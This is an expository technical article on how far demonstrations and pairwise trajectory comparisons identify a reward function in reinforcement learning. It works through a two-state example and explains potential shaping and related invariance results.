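# What Trajectory Comparisons Reveal About Rewards, Compared with Demonstrations

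## What does it mean for data to identify a reward?

A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to collect as large a total as it can. Engineers can write the function by hand for simple tasks. For many real tasks this is hard to do well, and an agent that maximises a badly written reward can score highly while doing something nobody wanted. Reward learning is the part of machine learning that instead infers the reward function from behaviour that people demonstrate or judge.

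Rewards are commonly learned from demonstrations or comparisons. With demonstrations, a person performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains the performance. With comparisons, a person picks the better of two recorded behaviours. In both cases, more than one reward usually fits the data, and no amount of extra data removes all of this ambiguity. The kind of data affects how much remains, and whether that does any harm depends on what the learned reward is used for.

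Work on demonstrations came first. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, which is still known by the name in the title. Researchers turned to comparisons for cases where nobody can give a good demonstration. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics, where the expert cares about what the whole swarm does and can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. The expert can still judge whether the latest run was better than the best one so far. In two simulated tests, the algorithm learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen such judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips of one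 to two seconds instead of whole runs, which the researchers estimated cut the human time per comparison by about a factor of ten. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons.

Researchers noticed this ambiguity early in work on both demonstrations and comparisons. Ng and Russell called it "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards all make the observed behaviour optimal, and proposed heuristics for choosing one. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero, partly because the comparisons did not determine where the rewards were centred. Describing the whole set is harder than picking one reward from it. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Ng and Russell did so for one case, where the demonstrator is optimal and the reward depends only on the current state. For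 comparisons, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found no earlier formal description and supplied one.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of a sequential task is a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with some fixed probability. This step is called a transition, written (s, a, s′), and the reward function R assigns it the number R(s, a, s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

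A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour from a start state onward, as a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a finite piece of a trajectory and may begin in any state; Skalse and colleagues use the word "fragment" for it. The return of either one is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the return of a segment its partial return, since it leaves out whatever happens after the segment ends.

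Formally, a trajectory never ends. To represent an episode that does end, the model uses an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives zero reward. The state in which an episode ends is called a terminal state.

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The optimal advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the expected return from acting optimally from the start. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse action.

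### A task with two states

Suppose every episode starts in state A, where the agent has two actions. "Stay" returns it to A with reward x. "Finish" takes it to the terminal state T with reward y. T is absorbing, with reward 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The true reward has x = −1 and y = 0, so the agent loses one point each time it stays.

The only thing that distinguishes one trajectory from another is n, the number of times the agent stays before it finishes. Staying n times earns x(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), and finishing after that earns γⁿy. With the shorthand d = (1−γ)y − x, the sum comes to

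G(n) = x/(1−γ) + γⁿ · d/(1−γ).

The first term, 10x, is the return from staying forever and is the same for every n. The second term has the sign of d and shrinks towards zero as n grows. So if d is positive, the agent should finish at once (n = 0). If d is negative, finishing at any n returns less than staying forever. If d is zero, all trajectories have the same return and every policy is optimal. Finishing is therefore the only optimal action exactly when d > 0. For example, if x = −1 and y = 0, then d = 1. Finishing at once returns 0, staying once and then finishing returns −1, and staying forever returns −10.

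A one-time reward of y is worth the same as a reward of (1−γ)y on every step forever, so d is this per-step equivalent of finishing minus the per-step reward for staying. When finishing is best, a single unnecessary "stay" lowers the return from y to x + γy, a loss of d, so the optimal advantage of staying is −d. When staying is best, the optimal advantage of finishing is d/(1−γ), or 10d.

A full reward table for this task has eight entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Two are the zero rewards in T, and four belong to transitions that never happen, such as choosing "stay" in A and landing in T. The remaining two are x and y, so each reward worth distinguishing is a point (x, y) in a plane. Any kind of data picks out some region of that plane containing the true point (−1, 0).

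Assuming a restricted form for the reward function also reduces the ambiguity, even without any data. If the reward could depend only on the state the agent is leaving, as in the case Ng and Russell described, then staying and finishing would earn the same amount, so x would equal y. The plane would shrink to a line that does not include the point (−1, 0).

### Rewards that the same data fit

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data which that reward would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy that a demonstrator with reward R would follow. For comparisons, f(R) is the full list of answers, or of answer probabilities, that a person with reward R would give over all the pairs on offer. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under f when

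f(R₁) = f(R₂).

The reward equivalence class of R is the set of all rewards equivalent to it. If the true reward is R*, a learner with unlimited data can determine only f(R*). A reasonable algorithm then converges to some reward in the class of R*, and which one depends on the algorithm's biases, for instance towards small numbers. The function f contains a model of how the person acts or answers, so the class is correct only if that model is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data are unlikely to match such models perfectly.

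In the two-state task, a source that reveals the set of optimal policies splits the plane into three classes: the half where d > 0, the half where d < 0, and the line between them. If a source instead gives the exact return of every trajectory, each class is a single point, because finishing at once returns y and staying forever returns 10x.

The second source is intuitively better, and the framework defines this formally. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g, written f ≤ g, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Equivalently, f can separate any two rewards that g can. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f is strictly less ambiguous than g. Exact returns are strictly less ambiguous than optimal policies here. Rewards with equal returns always have the same optimal policies. However, the rewards (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) have the same optimal policy but different returns, since staying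 forever gives −10 under the first and −20 under the second.

The order is only partial. If one source revealed only x and another revealed only y, each would distinguish rewards that the other could not, so neither would rank above the other.

If g can be computed from f, then f ≤ g, because any two rewards that give the same f also give the same g. Therefore, if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything computed from it.

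The same definition applies to uses of the reward. Let h(R) be what the user wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Then h tolerates the ambiguity of the source f when f ≤ h. In that case, all rewards with the same f(R) also have the same h(R), so it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm finds.

Whether ambiguity about the reward is tolerable depends on both the data source and how the reward will be used, and a small change of use can make it intolerable. For example, the rewards (−1, 0) and (1, 11) both make finishing optimal at γ = 0.9. Under the second, staying forever is worth 10 and finishing is worth 11. A source that reveals only the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 cannot distinguish the two rewards, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants that policy. At γ = 0.95, finishing is still best under (−1, 0), but under (1, 11) staying forever is worth 20 and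 beats finishing. Someone who learned the reward at γ = 0.9 and used it at γ = 0.95 could therefore end up with an agent that never finishes. Skalse makes the related point that a wrong reward is acceptable to someone who wants to imitate a demonstrator, if it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### Changes to the reward that can go unnoticed

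An equivalence class can be infinite, so Skalse and colleagues describe it through transformations, which are rules that turn one reward into another. A source f determines R up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. This means that every transformation in the set must leave the data unchanged, and the set must include every change of reward that does so.

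Potential shaping is the oldest of these that is specific to sequential tasks. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it as a way to give a learning agent extra hints without changing what is optimal. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′, where Φ is any function on states that is 0 at terminal states. In the two-state task, setting Φ(A) = −10 changes the reward for staying from −1 to −1 − 9 + 10 = 0 and the reward for finishing from 0 to 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. The penalty for delay has become a bonus for finishing, but d is still 1.

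The reason is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Along a segment of n steps, each intermediate state contributes its Φ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only the ends survive:

new G = old G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

For a whole trajectory, the term with γⁿ goes to zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after the start. For a segment, the change also depends on the state where the segment ends.

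If Φ has the same value k at every start state, the transformation is k-initial shaping, and the returns of all trajectories shift by the same amount. The two-state task has only one start state, so all shaping in it is k-initial, and k is −10 in the example. With a second start state, Φ could differ between the two, and the returns of trajectories from one would then shift by a different amount than the returns of trajectories from the other.

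Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Multiplying by 3 turns (−1, 0) into (−3, 0) and raises d from 1 to 3. The best action stays the same, but a mistake now loses three times as much reward. Both changes affect the returns as follows.

| Trajectory from A | Reward (−1, 0) | After shaping: (0, 10) | After scaling by 3: (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 0 | 10 | 0 |
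| Stay once, then finish | −1 | 9 | −3 |
| Stay twice, then finish | −1.9 | 8.1 | −5.7 |
| Stay forever | −10 | 0 | −30 |

Shaping preserves the gaps between trajectories' returns, while scaling preserves only the order of the returns and the relative sizes of the gaps. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that both preserve the optimal policies, and that no other kind of change is guaranteed to do so in every environment. Many more changes are harmless in a single known environment.

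One of them is S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their expected value the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, with a reward of 2 for the first and 4 for the second. Changing these rewards to 0 and 6 keeps the average at 3, so the action is as attractive as before, but a run that reaches the second state is now better than it was. In the two-state task, each action has only one possible outcome, so S′-redistribution can change only the rewards of transitions that never happen.

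A mask allows any change to the reward on a stated set of transitions. Setting the reward for "stay in A and land in T" to a million has no effect, because that transition is impossible. A mask can also cover transitions that are possible but unreachable. Suppose the agent could walk to A from a third state B, but no episode starts in B and no action leads there. Changing the reward for that walk from 0 to 500 doesn't affect the return of any trajectory that starts in A. It does change the return of a segment that starts in B, if someone constructs such a segment and shows it to a person.

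These transformations let us compare data sources without going back to the rewards themselves. Skalse and colleagues compare exact returns with the optimal expected return of each action in each state. S′-redistribution changes the exact returns but not the optimal expected returns, while shaping that is zero at the start states changes the optimal expected returns but not the exact returns. Each source therefore distinguishes some rewards that the other does not, so the two cannot be ranked by ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues also derive the full set of transformations that leave the data unchanged for several models of demonstrators and for comparisons of both trajectories and segments.

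### Two meanings of "identifiable"

Researchers use "identifiable" in two senses, and results that seem to conflict sometimes differ only in which sense is meant. Skalse and colleagues treat identification as a matter of degree. They state the class of rewards that fit the data equally well, and leave the user to check whether that ambiguity is acceptable for a given purpose.

Knox and colleagues treat identifiability as a yes-or-no property of a model of how people compare segments. They imagine a data set that contains every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every reward that best fits those data has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward. In the notation above, this is close to f ≤ h, where h(R) is the set of optimal policies for R.

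A large class of rewards can pass this test while a smaller one fails it. A source that reveals only that d > 0 leaves half the plane possible, but that is enough to determine what the agent should do. A source that reveals only that y = 0 narrows the possibilities to a line, but that line contains both (−1, 0), where the agent should finish, and (1, 0), where it should stay forever.

The definition of Knox and colleagues is also stricter in two respects. First, it treats the discount factor γ as unknown, so the data must determine the optimal policies without it, whereas Skalse and colleagues take γ as given. Second, it requires identifiability for every task and every segment length, so one counterexample is enough to make a model unidentifiable. Knox and colleagues prove their negative results by constructing small tasks as counterexamples. These results therefore leave open whether the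 data would suffice in a particular task that a user cares about. The classes of Skalse and colleagues depend on the task, so they can be used to determine this.

Knowing the set of optimal policies may also not be enough. In the two-state task, a policy that stays with probability p at each step has expected return y − pd/(1 − γp). When d is positive, this return falls as p rises, so knowing the best policy is enough to rank all such policies. In larger tasks, it may not be. Suppose three actions end an episode with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Swapping the last two rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged but reverses the order of the other two actions, so an agent that settles for second best under the swapped rewards would choose the action whose true reward is 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, because practical training often stops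 short of the optimum.

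## What do demonstrations fix?

Unlimited demonstrations reveal the demonstrator's policy, because in each state that keeps recurring, the fraction of visits on which the demonstrator chooses an action converges to the policy's probability of choosing it. The reward equivalence class therefore contains every reward that would lead the same demonstrator to the same policy, and its size depends on how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Skalse and colleagues derive the class for optimal demonstrators and for two kinds of noisy ones.

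### Optimal demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. Skalse and colleagues assume that when several actions tie for best, the demonstrator sometimes takes each of them. The policy then reveals only which actions are best in each state.

A new reward R₂ fits this policy exactly when one can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

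with equality for the demonstrated actions and only for them. The average runs over the possible next states S′. Skalse and colleagues call such a change of reward an optimality-preserving transformation. The number Ψ(s) turns out to be the optimal expected return from s under the new reward. This gives a recipe for building members of the class: choose any Ψ that is zero at terminal states, give each demonstrated action exactly the reward that brings its total to Ψ(s), and give every other action anything less.

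In the two-state task, Ψ(T) is 0 and the demonstrator always finishes. The equality for finishing gives y = Ψ(A), and the inequality for staying gives x + 0.9Ψ(A) < Ψ(A). Substituting y for Ψ(A) reduces the inequality to x < 0.1y, which is the condition d > 0. Optimal demonstrations therefore reveal only the sign of d.

The class can include rewards that have little to do with the demonstrator's goal. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action and 0 for every other action always fits the demonstrations.

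If a demonstrator may ignore some of the best actions when several tie, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action ties. Skalse and colleagues consider it demanding to assume that the demonstrator ignores none of them, but they think a violation does only mild damage, since the learner may mistake a best action for an inferior one but never the reverse. They also assume that the probabilities of tied actions depend only on which actions tie. Otherwise a demonstrator could in principle encode the whole reward function in the decimals of one probability.

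### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × optimal advantage), where the inverse temperature β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. For two actions in the same state, the log ratio of their probabilities is β times the difference between their advantages. Mistakes that lose more expected return are therefore rarer, and the frequency of a mistake measures how much it loses.

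With the true reward (−1, 0), staying has an optimal advantage of −1 and finishing has 0. At β = 1, the noisy demonstrator finishes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. A learner who observes this frequency can compute d = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. This restricts the reward to the line 0.1y − x = 1, whereas the optimal demonstrator's behavior restricted it only to half the plane.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The proof first recovers the optimal advantages from the policy. The most probable action in each state has an advantage of zero, and the probability ratios give the rest. Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal advantages. Let Φ(s) be the optimal expected return from s under R₁ minus the same quantity under R₂. Shaping R₁ with Φ lowers the expected return of every action in s by Φ(s),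 so the shaped R₁ and R₂ agree on the optimal expected return of every action. They must then agree on each action's expected immediate reward, since that is the action's expected return minus the discounted expected return from the next state. They can differ only in how they spread the immediate reward over the possible next states, which is S′-redistribution.

The second noisy demonstrator, the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, receives a bonus at every step on top of the reward. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of its action choice, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which weighs each action as if all later actions will be optimal, it takes into account its own later randomness and the bonuses this will earn. Skalse and colleagues prove that its behaviour still determines the reward up to the same transformations,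 potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

The next table gives the probability of finishing in the two-state task at β = 1, assuming the entropy bonus stops when the episode ends.

| Reward (x, y) | d | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.648 |
| (0, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.648 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | anything between 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.165 |
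| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator finishes less often because staying gives it another step with a bonus. When the reward is zero everywhere, it stays most of the time for the bonus alone. A learner who knows this can still recover d from the probability p of finishing, because d = [(1−γ) ln p − ln(1−p)]/β. If the learner instead assumed that p = 0.648 came from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it would infer d = 0.61, so it needs the right model of the demonstrator.

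Both noisy demonstrators leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than the optimal one. Either noisy policy determines which actions are best, but knowing only the best actions does not reveal how much better they are than the alternatives.

This advantage depends on knowing β. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward (−1, 0) and β = 3 finishes with probability 0.953, as does one with reward (−3, 0) and β = 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring why travellers choose their routes and activities, notes more generally that rescaling the reward can be undetectable if the scale of the noise changes with it. If β is unknown, noisy demonstrations in the two-state task reveal only the sign of d, which optimal demonstrations also reveal. In larger tasks, noisy demonstrations still reveal more than optimal ones, because the ratios between the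 rewards lost through different mistakes don't depend on β.

The result also assumes unlimited data, and the more reliable the demonstrator, the more data it takes to see a mistake. At β = 10 and d = 1, the demonstrator mistakenly stays about once in 22,000 choices, so a thousand demonstrations would probably contain no mistakes and look like those of an optimal demonstrator.

The departures from the best action need not be mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the maximum-causal-entropy model coincides with the economists' dynamic discrete choice model. In that model, people always pick what is best for them at the moment, but each option's value includes a random component hidden from the researcher. With suitably scaled random components, the two models predict the same behaviour from the same reward, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish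 them. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for the economists' version, that choices fix the reward only up to shaping.

### One free number for each state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the class of a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator in a way that makes its size easy to see. They consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v on the states. Then exactly one reward makes the demonstrator follow π and expect a total of v(s), bonuses included, from each state s:

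R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

The policy determines the first term, and the other two are potential shaping with Φ = −v. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only n(k−1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the two-state task, the only free number is v(A), because nothing happens after the end. Setting it to 0.434 gives the true reward (−1, 0), and setting it to 0 gives (−1.04, −0.43), which lies on the same line.

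If v is zero everywhere, the reward is the log-probability of each action divided by β, as if the demonstrator never looked ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms tacitly assume such a demonstrator. Their result explains why this assumption can fit the demonstrations perfectly. A policy reflects the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to, and the demonstrations do not separate the two.

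Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, Kang explains, that action is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies its cost. In the two-state task, assuming y = 0 gives x = −1, while assuming y = 10 gives x = 0. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so the extra information comes entirely from the researcher.

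Demonstrations in a second environment can supply the missing information instead. Cao and colleagues prove that if demonstrators with the same reward act under two discount factors, or under two sets of transition probabilities, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the two settings differ enough. Suppose the demonstrations at γ = 0.9 give 0.1y − x = 1 and those at γ = 0.5 give 0.5y − x = 1. The two lines cross only at (−1, 0). The constant is also determined here, because the reward in T is zero by definition. With finite data, the settings must differ substantially. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the second measurement would shift the estimate of y by 1.

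In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner plays a game with a noisily optimal second player and creates the different environments for that player by changing its own behaviour. The learner tries to recover only as much of the other player's reward as matters strategically.

Potential shaping contains the discount factor, so the class of rewards that fit the demonstrations also depends on how the demonstrator discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers demonstrators whose preferences between two future rewards may change as the rewards come closer. For tasks with a maximum episode length, it proves that demonstrations from noisy demonstrators who foresee these changes determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

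### States the demonstrator never visits

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the policy in every state. Recorded demonstrations show the policy only in states the demonstrator visits. A noisy demonstrator has some chance of taking each action, so it eventually visits every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues prove that learning from these demonstrations instead of the full policy then adds only one ambiguity, which is that rewards on unreachable transitions can take any value.

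Optimal demonstrators leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose A had a third action, "detour", leading to a state C where the agent can collect a prize and end the episode. A demonstrator who always finishes at once never shows what it would do in C. A prize of 100 fits the demonstrations if the reward for the detour itself is below -90. Otherwise the detour would be at least as good as finishing, which returns 0, and the demonstrator would have taken it. The rewards in unvisited states can therefore vary greatly, but the rewards for the steps leading into those states must offset any large gains there. A noisy demonstrator would sometimes take the detour, and how often it did so would reveal the combined value of the detour and the prize.

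Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes, for example, a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to continuous states and actions for maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators and episodes of fixed length. They prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes in situations that arise with probability zero. Equivalently, the behaviour is the same if the actions that the demonstrator takes in any given state are all equally good under a third reward, defined as the difference between the two.

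They also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and energy use. Demonstrations leave the same combinations of weights undetermined, whatever the true weights are. For the remaining combinations, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

### What no demonstration reveals

Some facts about the reward cannot be learned from any of the three demonstrators. Suppose half of all episodes start in a second state B, with the same two actions and rewards as A. Shaping with Φ(B) = −100 and Φ(A) = 0 changes the reward for staying in B from −1 to 9 and the reward for finishing from 0 to 100. This makes every trajectory from B worth 100 more. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 still finishes with probability 0.731 in both states, because the demonstrator never chooses where to start.

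The same limit appears in work on robot learning. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) extracts a score for every action from a policy learned from demonstrations. The scores rank the actions within a state exactly, but scores from different states cannot be compared because each state has its own unknown offset.

Letting the person choose between A and B would not fully solve this. Suppose an earlier state has one path to A and another to B. The person's choices would depend on each path's reward plus 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to. Someone who likes being in B and someone who likes the walk to B would make the same choices. The choices would reveal the relative worth of A and B only if the learner already knew the rewards of the two paths.

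This matters to someone who wants to use the learned reward to decide where episodes should start, but not to someone who wants a good policy for the same task, since the agent doesn't choose its start state either.

When an action has random outcomes, demonstrations also don't reveal the reward for each one. Suppose "finish" delivers a parcel, which arrives intact or broken with equal probability. The rewards could be 0 for both outcomes, or 50 for an intact parcel and −50 for a broken one. The average is 0 in either case, and the person must decide before knowing the outcome, so the demonstrations are identical and cannot show whether the person minds broken parcels.

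This becomes a problem when the probabilities change. If better packaging reduces breakage to 10%, the expected reward for finishing is still 0 under the first reward but 40 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change, some reward in the class produces them all in the new environment. The ambiguity disappears if the reward cannot depend on the next state, but the learner is then assuming that an intact parcel and a broken one earn the same reward.

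## What do comparisons of whole trajectories fix?

Trajectory comparisons can show how a person values different start states and chance outcomes, which demonstrations don't reveal because the demonstrator chooses neither. Two trajectories may begin in different states, or may show the same action with good luck in one and bad luck in the other. Suppose a person sees pairs of whole trajectories, each possible from some start state, and says which is better. Suppose also that every pair is repeated often enough for the learner to know the probability of each answer.

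### From answers to returns

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as the one researchers use most often for such answers. With the return as the measure of quality, it gives the Boltzmann comparison. The person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂ with probability

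p = exp(βG(ξ₁)) / [exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))].

In the two-state task with β = 1, finishing immediately returns 0, and staying once before finishing returns −1. The person therefore prefers finishing immediately with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the returns grows. Staying forever returns −10, and the person would prefer it to finishing immediately in about one of every 22,000 comparisons.

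Dividing p by 1 − p leaves exp(β[G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)]), so the formula inverts to

G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)].

The log-odds that one trajectory is preferred to another, divided by β, equal the difference between their returns. Any trajectory can therefore serve as a reference. Comparing the others with it gives their returns relative to the reference, and subtracting one relative return from another gives the difference between those two trajectories' returns.

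The learner can then use the remaining pairs to check its model of the person. Finishing at once beats staying once by 1, and staying once beats staying twice by 0.9, so finishing at once must beat staying twice by 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.870. If people's answers to that pair settled at some other rate, no reward would fit all three pairs, and the learner would know that the model was wrong.

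The return of the reference trajectory stays unknown, because adding 50 to every return would change none of the differences and so none of the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general rule that pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

In the two-state task, the return of staying m times differs from that of staying n times by

G(m) − G(n) = 10(0.9ᵐ − 0.9ⁿ)d.

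Every comparison therefore measures the same quantity, d. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each answer probability as a constraint and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Here the first pair restricts the reward to the line 0.1y − x = 1, and every further pair gives the same line.

Drago and colleagues discuss a condition for rewards built from known features that explains why the further pairs do not help. For each pair, the learner totals each feature along both trajectories and subtracts one set of totals from the other. Comparisons determine all the feature weights when these differences point in enough independent directions to cover every feature. In the two-state task, let the features be the discounted numbers of stays and finishes, with weights x and y. The totals are (0, 1) for finishing at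 once, (1, 0.9) for staying once and (1.9, 0.81) for staying twice. Subtracting the first totals from the other two gives (1, −0.1) and (1.9, −0.19). These point in the same direction, so the answers depend on x and y only through x − 0.1y.

### Why only shaping and a mask remain

Two rewards R and R′ produce the same comparisons exactly when their returns differ by a constant k, so that G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − k for every possible trajectory ξ from a start state. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when k-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions turn R into R′.

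One direction follows from how shaping changes returns. The shaping terms along a trajectory cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). In k-initial shaping, Φ(s₀) is k at every start state, so every return falls by k. A mask of unreachable transitions changes no return, because no trajectory from a start state contains them.

The other direction has to show that nothing else can lower every return by k. Let s be a state the agent can reach, ζ a path of n steps from a start state to s, and ξ any continuation from s onward. The path and the continuation together form a whole trajectory with return G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ). By assumption, switching from R to R′ lowers this return by k, so

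G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = (k − [G(ζ) − G′(ζ)]) / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain the continuation ξ, so every continuation from s loses the same amount. That amount does not depend on the path ζ to s either, because ζ does not appear on the left-hand side. The loss therefore depends only on s, and we can call it Φ(s).

This Φ has the properties that k-initial shaping requires. At a start state, the path can be empty, and the loss is k. At a terminal state, every continuation returns 0 under both rewards, and the loss is 0. Now take a single transition from s to s′ with action a. The return from s is the reward for this step plus γ times the return from s′, so the losses satisfy

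Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. This equation holds for every reachable transition, and the mask accounts for the unreachable ones.

The argument works because any path into s can precede any path out of it, and because the reward for a step cannot depend on earlier steps. If the reward could depend on the whole history, the comparisons would be consistent with more reward functions.

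In the two-state task, shaping with k = 5 turns the reward (−1, 0) into (−1.5, −5). This lowers each return by 5, so the probability that the person prefers finishing at once to staying once is still 0.731.

### What exact returns would add

If the person could state the exact return of every trajectory, k would have to be 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that these returns determine the reward up to shaping with Φ = 0 at every start state and a mask of unreachable transitions. Adding a single exact return to the comparisons would give the same information, because the comparisons already determine every other return relative to it.

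The value of k matters when deciding whether to run the task at all. The rewards (−1, 0) and (0, 10) fit the same comparisons, but the best possible return is 0 under the first and 10 under the second. If each episode cost 3 to run, the task would be worth running only under the second reward, and comparisons between runs cannot show which reward is right.

Even exact returns do not show at which step the agent earns a reward. Suppose the agent passes through a middle state M. Setting Φ(M) = 10 adds 9 to the reward for the step into M and subtracts 10 from the reward for the step out of it. The second step comes later, so discounting reduces its 10 to 9 and the return stays the same. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons do not uniquely identify the reward for each step, and in its method people also record the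 reasons for their preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences between full trajectories and accepts that this makes it harder for the learner to divide a total among the steps. More data can make that division easier, but no number of whole-trajectory comparisons can remove the difficulty caused by shaping.

### What comparisons add to noisy demonstrations

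In the earlier example with a second start state B, shaping with Φ(B) = −100 made every trajectory from B worth 100 more without changing any demonstration, but it does change comparisons. When a person compares two trajectories that finish at once, one from each start state, both return 0 under the original reward, so the person picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the person almost always picks the one that starts in B. Comparisons therefore determine how much more starting in one state is worth than starting in another.

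Trajectory comparisons also determine the reward for each chance outcome. Suppose the action "gamble" ends the episode with a reward of +10 or −10, with equal probability, while "decline" always ends it with 0. As with the parcels, only the average reward affects a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Both actions average 0, so the demonstrator chooses each half the time.

A person comparing recordings sees how the gamble turned out. At β = 1, they prefer a recording of a winning gamble to one of declining with probability 0.99995, and prefer declining to a losing gamble with the same probability. The log-odds of preferring the gamble are therefore 10 for the win and −10 for the loss, which are the two rewards. This assumes that the person judges a run by what it earned. Someone who judged whether gambling was a sensible decision would answer differently.

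Because the comparisons fix the two rewards separately, a learner could use them to work out that the gamble's expected reward would be 8 if the chance of winning rose to 90%. It could not work this out from the demonstrations alone. More generally, rewards that fit the comparisons differ only by shaping on the transitions the agent can reach, and shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. A reward learned from comparisons therefore still leads to the right policy after the odds change, provided that the discount factor stays the same and the change does not let the agent reach new transitions.

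Comparisons make these gains without losing any information that recorded demonstrations provide. Every k-initial shaping is also a potential shaping, and neither comparisons nor recorded demonstrations constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. So any reward that fits all the comparisons would also fit the recorded demonstrations of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. A learner who knew what the demonstrator would do in unreachable states would have information that these comparisons lack.

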